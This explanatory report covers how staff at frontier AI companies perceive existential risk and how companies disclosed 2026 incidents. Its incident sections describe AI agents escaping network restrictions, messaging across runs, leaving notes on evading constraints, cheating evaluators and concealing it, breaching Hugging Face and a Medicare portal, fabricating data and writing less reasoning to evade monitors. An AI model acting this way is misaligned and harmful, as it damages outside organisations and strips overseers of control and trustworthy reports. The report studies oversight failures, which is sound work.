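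A team at University College London got very different results when it asked 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, according to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). Malicious use came first, with 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation. Adding everyone who named alignment and control or human disempowerment to the 3% still gives a total below 9%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting of the answers, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share naming existential risk was about the same in industry as in universities.

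The two results are compatible. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about fake videos, because she has seen some this week. Similarly, far more American voters thought extinction likely than ranked AI among their top two issues. O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3% as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets. The figure fairly describes researchers' priorities, but the other 97% do not necessarily think the danger is imaginary.

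Both surveys probably missed most of the people Coxon had in mind. AI Impacts thinks researchers at frontier companies are under-represented in its sample, because those companies now publish less in the venues it draws on. In the London survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that an earlier AI Impacts survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose authors might well give lower estimates of the risk.

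Experts give higher figures when asked about catastrophe more broadly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgements of 272 experts in late 2025. They thought that if companies and governments carried on as usual, 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. A financial loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic, so these figures are weak evidence about the risk of extinction. The experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to these risks, but gave developers and governments most of the responsibility for dealing with them.

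Researchers may also keep quiet out of professional caution. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic in the field, traces this caution to the "AI winters", when the field had a bad reputation because earlier researchers had overpromised. Academics learned to stress results over predictions. The paper also reports that some of the author's colleagues, when asked, say they expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task soon enough, yet seem to live as they did before. If some AI company staff are like this, a briefing might not tell them anything new or change what they do.

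### Field's survey of 111 experts

None of these surveys tested whether researchers know the arguments for taking extinction seriously. Field (2025) tried to test this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe). He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He also contacted about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers on ERA:AI, a Cambridge fellowship that funded his work.

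Two thirds of the respondents were academics. The job percentages he reports fit a total of about 86 answers, which would mean roughly 14 people from industry and only eight safety researchers, most of them from his own fellowship.

Respondents rated how well they knew eight terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. They also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). To write the statements, Field used Claude to pull the main objections out of 42 interviews that another researcher had held with AI experts. Five of them show where the groups differed:

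| Statement | Share of all who agreed | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Human-beating AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
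| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

People are most likely to quote the 77% who think researchers should be concerned, which Field's abstract rounds to 78%. That figure is less striking beside the 43% who think the risks are overstated. At least a fifth must think both, which is reasonable, since a person can favour caution about a danger and still find the warnings exaggerated.

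Field found that the beliefs fell into two clusters. In one, which he calls "AI as controllable tool", people tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can turn them off, and that the risks are overstated. In the other, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should be concerned. People who leaned towards the first view also tended to want AI that outperforms humans to arrive sooner. Field's analysis shows which beliefs tend to go together but not how many people hold each set, and many experts may mix the two.

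One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims. For example, a system that proves theorems and one that keeps a warehouse on schedule would both do better with more computing power, and neither could do its job if someone switched it off. Each might therefore resist being switched off, even without anything like a fear of death. In Field's survey, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The abstract gives the 21% as the share who "had heard of" the idea, which is too low because some of the others had heard of it too.

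People can know an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation, more than knew much about instrumental convergence. Specialists also forget, or never learn, terms from their own subject. Some 41% were unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine-learning courses, while 33% were unfamiliar with the AI alignment problem. A company could therefore make test reports easier for its engineers to understand by replacing technical terms with plain descriptions.

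### Why unfamiliarity may not explain low concern

People who knew the safety terms less well were also less worried. One of the terms was "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

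Only about 25 people knew the term that well, so the 15% is around four people. The link between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers (0.23 squared).

Even a strong correlation could arise because people who already fear AI are more likely to read about it and learn the vocabulary. Safety researchers also have to know these terms for their jobs, and most chose the work because they were worried. In a sample of this size, eight such people could produce part of the correlation by themselves. Climate scientists' knowledge and worry go together for similar reasons, and that alone doesn't prove that a course in climate science makes people worry.

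To test whether warnings change people's views, Field also randomly assigned each person one of four short readings, then put the nine statements to them again. Three of the readings were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the programmer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction or AI that outperforms humans. Readers liked Russell's text best. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the differences between them were too small to distinguish from chance.

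This result gives little support to the idea that experts would worry if someone simply explained the argument to them, but it doesn't refute it. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. They also spent only five minutes with an article, which is a weak substitute for months on a safety team.

Some of the sceptics gave reasons that more reading might not change. One objected to predicting the future by extending a line on a graph, since the same method would eventually predict transistors smaller than the smallest meaningful length in physics. He understood the argument he was rejecting, though he may be wrong about AI. A manager who assumes that unworried engineers haven't heard the case for AI risk could be repeating it to people who already know it.

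### People who have worked in technology

The closest published figure for employees who are not researchers comes from a YouGov poll of 2,177 adult American citizens, conducted from 18 February to 1 March 2026. YouGov asked whether they were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were very or somewhat concerned and 51% were not. Among all adults, 41% were concerned.

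That two-point gap is almost certainly too small to mean anything. YouGov did not report how many technology workers it surveyed, but if they were a tenth of the sample, the margin of error for their group alone would be about seven points. The question also covered every technology, not just AI, so a person who fears nuclear weapons or engineered viruses should have answered yes.

People who have "ever worked in the technology industry" are also a very wide group. It could include phone sellers and printer repairers, and probably almost nobody from Anthropic or OpenAI. The poll does count against the idea that working around technology makes people much calmer or much more frightened about extinction. People in this group were somewhat more likely to expect that a technology would eventually become more intelligent than people (54%, against 46% of all adults), but that had no obvious effect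 on their fear.

### Thieves and models as threats

A security team starts from a threat model, a description of who might attack, what they want and how they could get in. At most companies the attackers are people, such as criminals who want a ransom, spies who want secrets, or an angry employee who copies files before leaving. Guarding model weights from such people is familiar work.

To an AI safety researcher, "AI security" may also mean protecting people from the AI. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations between May and July 2026. Agents that OpenAI was deliberately running got round network restrictions, communicated between runs that staff had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems, as well as Hugging Face's, without anyone breaking in from outside.

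The two kinds of threat call for different responses, roughly as follows:

| | A thief who wants the weights | A model that oversteps its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Where the attack starts | Outside, or with a bribed or impostor employee | Inside, on machines where staff started the model |
| How it gets access | Stolen passwords, infected attachments | Permissions that staff gave the model, or flaws it finds |
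| Likely sign in the logs | A strange login or a large outgoing transfer | A routine job that does something nobody asked for |
| First step | Lock the account and block the connection | Stop the run and check other runs of the same model |
| Who can help | The employee whose account it is | The evaluators who have seen the model's past behaviour |

Suppose an engineer sees a testing account read a file of passwords. If she considers only human intruders, she will conclude that someone has stolen the account, change its password and look for the thief. But if a model is using the account, it may still be running and able to read the new password from the same place. The problem would then continue even though she followed her instructions correctly. If she had heard that evaluators saw this model collect passwords the week before, she would probably have stopped the run first.

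The gap is narrower than it looks in the table, because security teams have long planned for threats from insiders. They give each person as little access as possible, keep logs, and assume that someone will eventually get in. These measures also work on a model, and an engineer can set them up without having an opinion on superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor think known methods would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

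A model differs from a bad employee in ways that matter for security work. A company can run hundreds of copies of it at once, the threat of prison doesn't deter it, and it may be able to read the document that explains how the company monitors it. An engineer who treats the model as just another user account could miss these differences.

It is unclear how common this blind spot is. Khlaaf remarked that cybersecurity experts were the least alarmed by the Hugging Face attack. Perhaps they recognised a badly configured network and knew how to fix it. Or they may have judged the event only as a break-in, because preventing break-ins is their job and a decade of vendors selling "AI-powered" products has given them reason to distrust large claims. Khlaaf's remark fits either explanation, and she was talking about the profession in general, not the teams inside AI companies. Those teams have had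 reason to think about models since at least July, and Anthropic explicitly treats AI systems as possible insiders in its plans for its logs. No one seems to have published a survey asking security staff at any frontier company which threats they plan for.

### Silence and misjudged colleagues

An employee may know about a danger and keep it to herself. "Organizational Silence", a 2000 paper by the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, proposes a theory of how this can become normal across an organisation, without reporting measurements. In their account, the silence begins with managers who dislike bad news and who believe that staff are self-interested, that management knows best, and that agreement is healthy. Such managers make decisions centrally and set up few ways for staff to report problems. Employees compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is dangerous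 or pointless.

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when the members of a group privately share a view, but each sees the others behave as if they disagreed and wrongly concludes that almost no one else holds it. In a 1993 study, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students were less comfortable with heavy drinking on campus than they thought the average student was. The average student's comfort is the average of the students' own answers, so many of them must have overestimated it.

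If people stay quiet because they wrongly think their colleagues disagree with them, a single anonymous poll could be enough to correct the mistake. But if they fear their managers, learning that colleagues agree may give them courage without removing the danger of speaking up.

The messages that followed Coxon's resignation are a partial test of both ideas, and they are strong evidence against pluralistic ignorance among researchers at Anthropic. People in the group chat weren't surprised that a colleague was afraid. One wrote that he had taken "the group chat public" and called this a good thing, according to The Irish Times. Some AI workers joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed and the private safety chats they belonged to, so they can't think they are the only ones who worry.

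Morrison and Milliken's concept of organisational silence doesn't fit these researchers well either, because they were silent mainly with outsiders, not with executives. Leahy's explanation, that they feared seeming too alarmist, is a campaigner's interpretation of other people's motives, but events after the resignation suggest he was at least partly right. Within days, Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, had called for AI companies to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind had written that he worried AI would kill everyone. They may have held back until someone else went first, or they may have spoken that week because reporters were listening.

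Coxon described something similar among executives. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that they phrase things in the press "to sound sensible" but that he heard the same people express fear privately. If he is right, an office manager who knows her executives only through their public remarks could think they are less afraid than they are. This is one former employee's account, and the chief executives of both his former employers have warned publicly about the danger.

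Pluralistic ignorance is more plausible among employees outside research, who may never see the chats. Managers may be poor judges of what these employees keep to themselves. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports that, in a survey of 2,400 executives and employees at ordinary firms, 90% of the executives believed staff were comfortable raising concerns about AI. Those concerns were about errors in workplace tools, so the figure can't be applied to concerns about extinction risk at an AI company.

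Outsiders can't tell whether an employee who says nothing about existential risk is afraid to speak or has no view on it. Some probably have no view, since many people see their work as just a job. Someone who joined five weeks ago to process invoices, for example, may have no opinion on whether the company's product could end the world.

### The missing survey of staff

No representative survey of non-specialist staff at frontier AI companies appears to have been published. The closest attempt is a survey by Coventry University and AIWI, a non-profit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part, including those in sales or security. The questions cover which concerns staff could raise, what stops them, how companies evaluate concerns and which reporting channels exist. AIWI has promised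 a report, but no results appear to have come out by late November 2026.

Surveys of company staff will be valuable as testimony, but their percentages will be unreliable because people choose whether to take part. Suppose 20% of a company's staff are worried, and 30% of the worried staff respond but only 10% of the others do. Worried people will then make up 43% of the responses. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the typical audience member at a public event at Harvard put the risk at around 50% before it began, ten times the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The questions differed slightly, but most of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

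AIWI tells survey participants that it collects no metadata, such as when and how someone answers, but it also says it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to keep out impostors. These statements may be consistent if the survey software records only how someone moves through the questions, but an employee who fears retaliation is likely to notice the wording.

A better survey would begin with a complete staff list, including contractors, and choose people at random within each kind of job. A university could run it, so that the company would supply the names but never see who answered. If a company had 400 security staff, 100 responses from a random selection would measure their views to within about nine points. The survey should also include people who left in the past year, because the most worried may have gone. It would need to ask at least the following:

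- Have you heard the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and where did you first hear it?
- How likely do you think it is, and over what period?
- Which of these findings about our models have you heard of? (The list would mix real published findings with one invented one, to show how many people are guessing.)
- What share of your colleagues do you think are seriously worried?
- In the past year, have you had a concern about a model and not raised it? If so, why not?
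- For security staff: a testing account has just read a file of passwords. What do you do first?

Comparing how worried employees are with how worried they think their colleagues are would measure pluralistic ignorance. If 60% of the sales staff were worried but the staff guessed, on average, that only 25% were, that would be a large misunderstanding, which the company could reduce with one email. Asking employees why they hadn't raised a concern would show whether they were afraid or uninterested. The question about the password file would show how many engineers think of the model as a possible intruder. Asking it again a month after a serious incident would show whether the company's warning had reached the night shift.

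## What happened when AI companies held information back

A company may warn people late because poor monitoring kept it from finding the problem sooner, or because it knew and chose to wait. Outsiders can't tell which happened until someone publishes a timeline. Even then, it can be hard to say when the company knew, because an on-call engineer may see the problem weeks before any executive does.

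### OpenAI before 2025

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the whole staff at a meeting that April and informed the board, but did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024. According to the newspaper, the executives did not disclose it because they thought the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners and was probably a private individual without ties to a foreign government. Some employees worried that a Chinese spy might do the same.

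OpenAI deliberately withheld news of the breach from the public, but told everyone at the April meeting, including non-specialists. A few hundred people then kept the secret for about 15 months, which is weak evidence against the fear that bad news will reach the press as soon as all staff hear it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI later that year, thought its security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important secrets. He wrote a memo saying so to colleagues and managers, and later sent it to members of the board. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. On a podcast that June, he said the company had reprimanded him for taking the memo to the board and told him this was why he was being fired rather than warned. The official reason was a leak. He said he had shown three outside researchers a safety planning document, with the sensitive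 parts removed, to get their comments. OpenAI told the New York Times that it had not fired him over his security concerns and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

The two accounts conflict, and outsiders have no good way to tell which is right. The answer may not have mattered much to other employees. A security engineer with the same worry had seen a colleague go to the board and then lose his job, and she could hardly check the company's explanation.

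Information can also be withheld from a company's directors. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Six months later Helen Toner, one of the directors, said on a podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned the company's start-up fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. The directors themselves told almost nobody except their lawyers before they dismissed Altman, because they expected him to stop them, and afterwards they explained little to the staff. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

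OpenAI responded by citing the findings of a law firm that had reviewed the events for the new board. The firm concluded that trust between Altman and the directors had broken down, but that concerns about product safety or security had not caused the dismissal. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, repeated this when Toner spoke out. The finding is about why the directors acted, so it doesn't contradict her claim that they received inaccurate information. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

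### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case, because OpenAI published a timeline that goes back months. By late May 2026, its agents, which are models that work through long tasks on their own, were leaving one another messages on an internal file server. Some had reached the internet from a test environment that should have prevented it. An internal team noticed both. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted the company's security responders, who traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

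On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic brought the file server down. Responders found signs that someone had taken administrator control of it, so they took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and warned the software's maker. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet.

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, ran their own commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face stopped the attack and announced it on 16 July. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own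 data was safe.

On 19 July OpenAI received another alert, this time about its own systems, which the agents had also broken into. The next day responders found Hugging Face users' login credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and the companies realised that they might be investigating the same intruder. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

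OpenAI says the delay happened because it didn't know. In August it conceded that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response, and it estimated that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Nearly all of the delay came before OpenAI made the connection. Once it had, it told the victim the same day and the public the next day.

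The evidence for this is weaker for May and June than for July. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the warnings OpenAI missed in the earlier months therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI itself.

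Three insiders told Reuters that there had been signs of unusual behaviour before the attack, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*. In one case, an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's constraints. One of the three also said that monitoring systems had become disconnected during earlier tests. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but would not specify them. OpenAI later confirmed in a timeline that agents had been leaving messages since May, so the sources were probably right about the notes. The claim about monitoring is harder to assess because it came from one person.

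The agents had read 956 secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. After the attack, OpenAI shut down the research model that had led it, along with related models, but overlooked one version until 29 July. Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena. OpenAI still did not publish the exact instructions it had given the agents, and did not answer Forlini's question about them. Hugging Face, the company attacked, had included lines of code and evidence from its systems in its account, so a security engineer at another AI company could probably learn more from that account than from OpenAI's.

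### What OpenAI's security staff knew

In this case, some OpenAI staff knew about the danger before their leaders did. OpenAI wrote that in early July the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", although responders had found the board more than a week earlier.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anybody hid the discovery. The company's explanation, which is plausible, is that such behaviour does not always fit the usual kinds of safety or security incident. A researcher who sees an agent cheat on a test may think of reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. OpenAI sees so much reward hacking that it would be hard to treat each case as an emergency. A security engineer who sees a compromised server looks for the weakness and fixes it, as the responders did in July. Both responses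 are sensible, but neither leads anyone to ask what hundreds of agents might do if they kept sharing what they had learned.

The on-call staff knew that agents were behind the activity and that the agents were communicating, but they still judged that the test could continue. It is unclear whether they had heard that the internal team saw agents get onto the internet in May. If they had, they would have had a better reason to stop the test, though they might have let it run anyway. Four people told Reuters that OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once, which produce data too quickly for employees to watch everything.

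Researchers inside the companies also seem to have learned only afterwards how far back the problem went. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, as saying in August that the researchers were worried because the problem was "more long-term and widespread than they initially thought". Shipper is an outsider repeating what he has heard, but OpenAI's timeline, published 16 days later, fits his description.

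In June, an OpenAI engineer with doubts about a test could leave it running because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. The company now expects the security, safety and research teams who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

An incident on 20 September tested the new system. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*, an OpenAI research model in training got past its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. Then the automatic "kill switch" failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before engineers stopped it by hand. Better communication could not have helped much, because this time the warning had reached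 the right people almost at once.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents entered a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. They accessed some of the public and non-public files held there by Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare. OpenAI knew about this in August but did not notify the government until 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September.

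OpenAI had meanwhile begun to publish other incidents. On 16 September it described six cases in which models had, without permission, covered up mistakes, made up data or put files on the open internet, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). It also promised to investigate and report such "misalignment" from then on. In the week of Coxon's resignation, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had admitted that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. He said that he wanted one and that other companies lacked one too.

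Altman gave OpenAI's explanation the day after Albanese spoke, addressing the company's recent disclosures in general. He wrote on X, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. He said OpenAI was trying to balance openness against the need to understand a huge quantity of agent logs and to work with the organisations affected.

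The size of the logs is a good explanation for why OpenAI did not notice until August. It is also a fair reason to wait before telling the public, because an early account might be wrong. It is a weaker reason to delay telling Services Australia, which could have checked its own records, closed the security gap and helped OpenAI find out what had happened. OpenAI may have had only a vague idea in August of which system its agents had entered, and a statistics portal is less sensitive than patients' medical records. But the agency's security staff could not judge how serious the incident was until September.

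### Anthropic's three breaches

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, in incidents dating back to April. The company said it found the cases in a review prompted by the Hugging Face attack. It said misconfigured test environments had given the models access to the open internet.

If that is right, nobody had the information for up to about three months, so the usual reasons people don't know something don't apply. The logs recorded the models' actions, but no one had checked them for break-ins. Anthropic published its findings nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face incident, so it cannot have held them back for long. It is less clear when the three organisations heard, or whether any Anthropic engineer noticed something odd in April and let it pass,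 as OpenAI's staff did in June. OpenAI's staff look worse than Anthropic's, but that may only be because OpenAI published a detailed timeline and Anthropic gave fewer details to criticise.

As a result, both companies paused some of their training while they investigated, and more cases came out. Hugging Face had published its account without knowing who the attacker was, which helped OpenAI identify its own agents. OpenAI's admission then led Anthropic to search its logs, and Meta reported in the following weeks that its models had hacked real systems too. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Without Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, some of these incidents might still be undiscovered.

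### Late detection and late disclosure

The table gives the dates for each incident. "Understood" means that the company had connected the event with its cause. In the Hugging Face case, this was well after the company's staff first saw warning signs.

| Incident | Happened | Company understood | Told those affected | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's messaging system | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | April 2023 (all staff) | July 2024, from the New York Times |
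| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August | 10 September | 24 September, from Australia's prime minister |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April 2026 | Second half of July | Not known | 30 July |
| OpenAI's training run | 20 September 2026 | Same day | Not known | Within about a week |

OpenAI took seven days after the end of the Hugging Face attack to recognise the agents as its own, then told the victim immediately. In the Medicare portal case, it took six to eleven weeks to find out and another 10 to 40 days to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. Only the delay in telling the government and the 15 months of public silence about the messaging system clearly count as withholding.

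OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in faster than the incident involving the Australian government, and it had less to gain from waiting. Hugging Face had already discovered the break-in, called the authorities and published an account that might have led investigators to OpenAI within days. The Australian government seems not to have noticed anything, so OpenAI could wait longer. Two cases are too few to show that companies disclose faster when someone else already knows, and OpenAI also had far more logs to read by August than in July. Still, a reporting deadline would matter most for incidents that nobody outside the company has noticed.

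### Resignations and organised staff

Some employees had stopped trusting the companies before most of these dates were public. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported that in February 2026 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were already warning about the technology, and that several left. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic partly to write poetry. These resignations are weak evidence about secrecy, because a researcher who knows everything about a company's tests can leave because of that knowledge.

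Coxon's departure on 8 September fits this description. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first", according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). In his view, they keep going because they believe no rival would be as responsible. He told the New York Times, in an article republished by The Irish Times, that the Hugging Face attack had added to his fears, but that his decision was "mostly a gradual emotional thing". In these remarks he objected to what Anthropic does with its knowledge, and did not accuse it of hiding its findings from its staff.

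Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic gave the company's side, though they agreed with much of what he had written. Evan Hubinger, its head of alignment research, said he believed the company was "trying its best". Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published that he thought no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep developing at full speed for much longer.

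Senior people were writing publicly about the danger, so a researcher could complain that her leaders carried on regardless, but not that they were silent. The staff who organised that autumn were mostly asking for a change of course. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon's post. The group wants stronger safeguards and aims to help workers act together to "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin suggested that people who stayed should think about how to use their leverage.

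Such a group might also change what employees find out. A sales manager who asks alone why a model's release has slipped may get a vague answer, and if she persists, her boss will know she is the one asking. If 300 employees ask for the same test result, the company can still refuse, but it would have to explain the refusal to all of them. The group would need to recruit beyond the research teams to do this.

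### The fears about unreleased models

By November, employees were describing findings that outsiders had no other way to learn about. Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had struggled to contain their unreleased models in tests, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some of these sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

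They described two technical difficulties. Companies improve models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward, sometimes by getting around their safety restrictions. Companies have also relied on reading the reasoning that models write out before they act, but the newest models reach complicated conclusions while writing down less of their reasoning, which leaves less to monitor. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", after which many current safeguards would stop working.

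In reply, OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company's responsibility starts in training, that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills printed, neither company disputed the employees' account of its tests or explained why it had not published the tests. The companies may have worried that publishing would reveal how a model gets past its monitors.

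The companies had been more open about what the same generation of models does well. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and OpenAI announced hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased model of its own. People following the news in November therefore knew that these models could do remarkable mathematics, but had to rely on anonymous sources to learn that they were hard to control. OpenAI's long account of the Hugging Face attack is an exception, but it came only after the model had broken into another company.

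Several of Mills's sources thought that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, whereas Marks had written in September that the most senior people worry most. Both could be true, since an executive may be very afraid of where AI is heading without having read the latest test results, and Marks may have meant senior researchers. The disagreement could also reflect differences between the companies, since Mills did not separate her sources' comments about OpenAI from those about Anthropic.

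Politicians responded to the report immediately, though mostly with statements. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said Americans deserve to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year to act. A hearing would help settle how much of the account is accurate, because a committee can ask a named witness which model she means, what it did, and who at the company knew.

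### The cases that stay secret

All these cases are known because someone revealed them, so they are a poor guide to how often withholding does harm. A secret usually comes out because something went wrong, a victim noticed or an employee was upset. If a manager shares a finding with only six people, and the team fixes the problem and no harm follows, no journalist will write about it.

A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose AI companies withhold 1,000 findings in a year, and withholding does harm in 20 cases, or 2%. Suppose also that 90% of the harmful cases become public, but only 1% of the harmless ones. The public would then learn of 18 harmful cases and about ten harmless ones. Someone who studied only those 28 cases would conclude that withholding does harm 64% of the time.

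The known cases may also understate how often holding information back causes harm and how serious that harm is. If thieves copied a model because a guard had never heard why the weights mattered, the company might not find out, or might find out and say nothing. Some former employees who could have spoken had signed OpenAI's agreements not to criticise the company. Outsiders cannot tell whether this error is larger than the opposite one.

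In September Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents, most of which were not public and had not, as far as anyone knew, caused real harm. OpenAI had published six in its announcement that month. Counting incidents exaggerates the danger, though, because many happened in tests designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. A company can run hundreds of thousands of these tests, and not announcing each incident is not a cover-up. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs where it could not finish the task otherwise. At that rate, about 670,000 such runs would produce 10,000 attempts.

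A better estimate would need a sample that doesn't depend on leaks. An outside auditor with access to the companies' full incident lists could pick 200 entries at random and record who had been told about each. A year later, the auditor would check whether anyone who hadn't been told had needed the information, such as the engineer on call or the owner of the system that the model had entered. The sample would have to include incidents that staff had closed as harmless, because on 27 June the people on duty at OpenAI saw no need to stop the test.

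## What employees may say, and what the law protects

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. These terms were part of the standard departure paperwork, so they applied to recruiters as well as safety researchers.

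Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, which put about $2 million at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI. After Vox reported on the agreements that month, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to equity. Vox then published company documents, bearing Altman's signature, that allowed OpenAI to take equity back. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel anyone's vested equity. It also released them from the promise, except where the company had promised the same in return. AIWI repeats an estimate from an online forum that the agreements had bound more than 500 people, of whom five had publicly confirmed their release. The number released is probably much higher, since few people have a reason to announce it.

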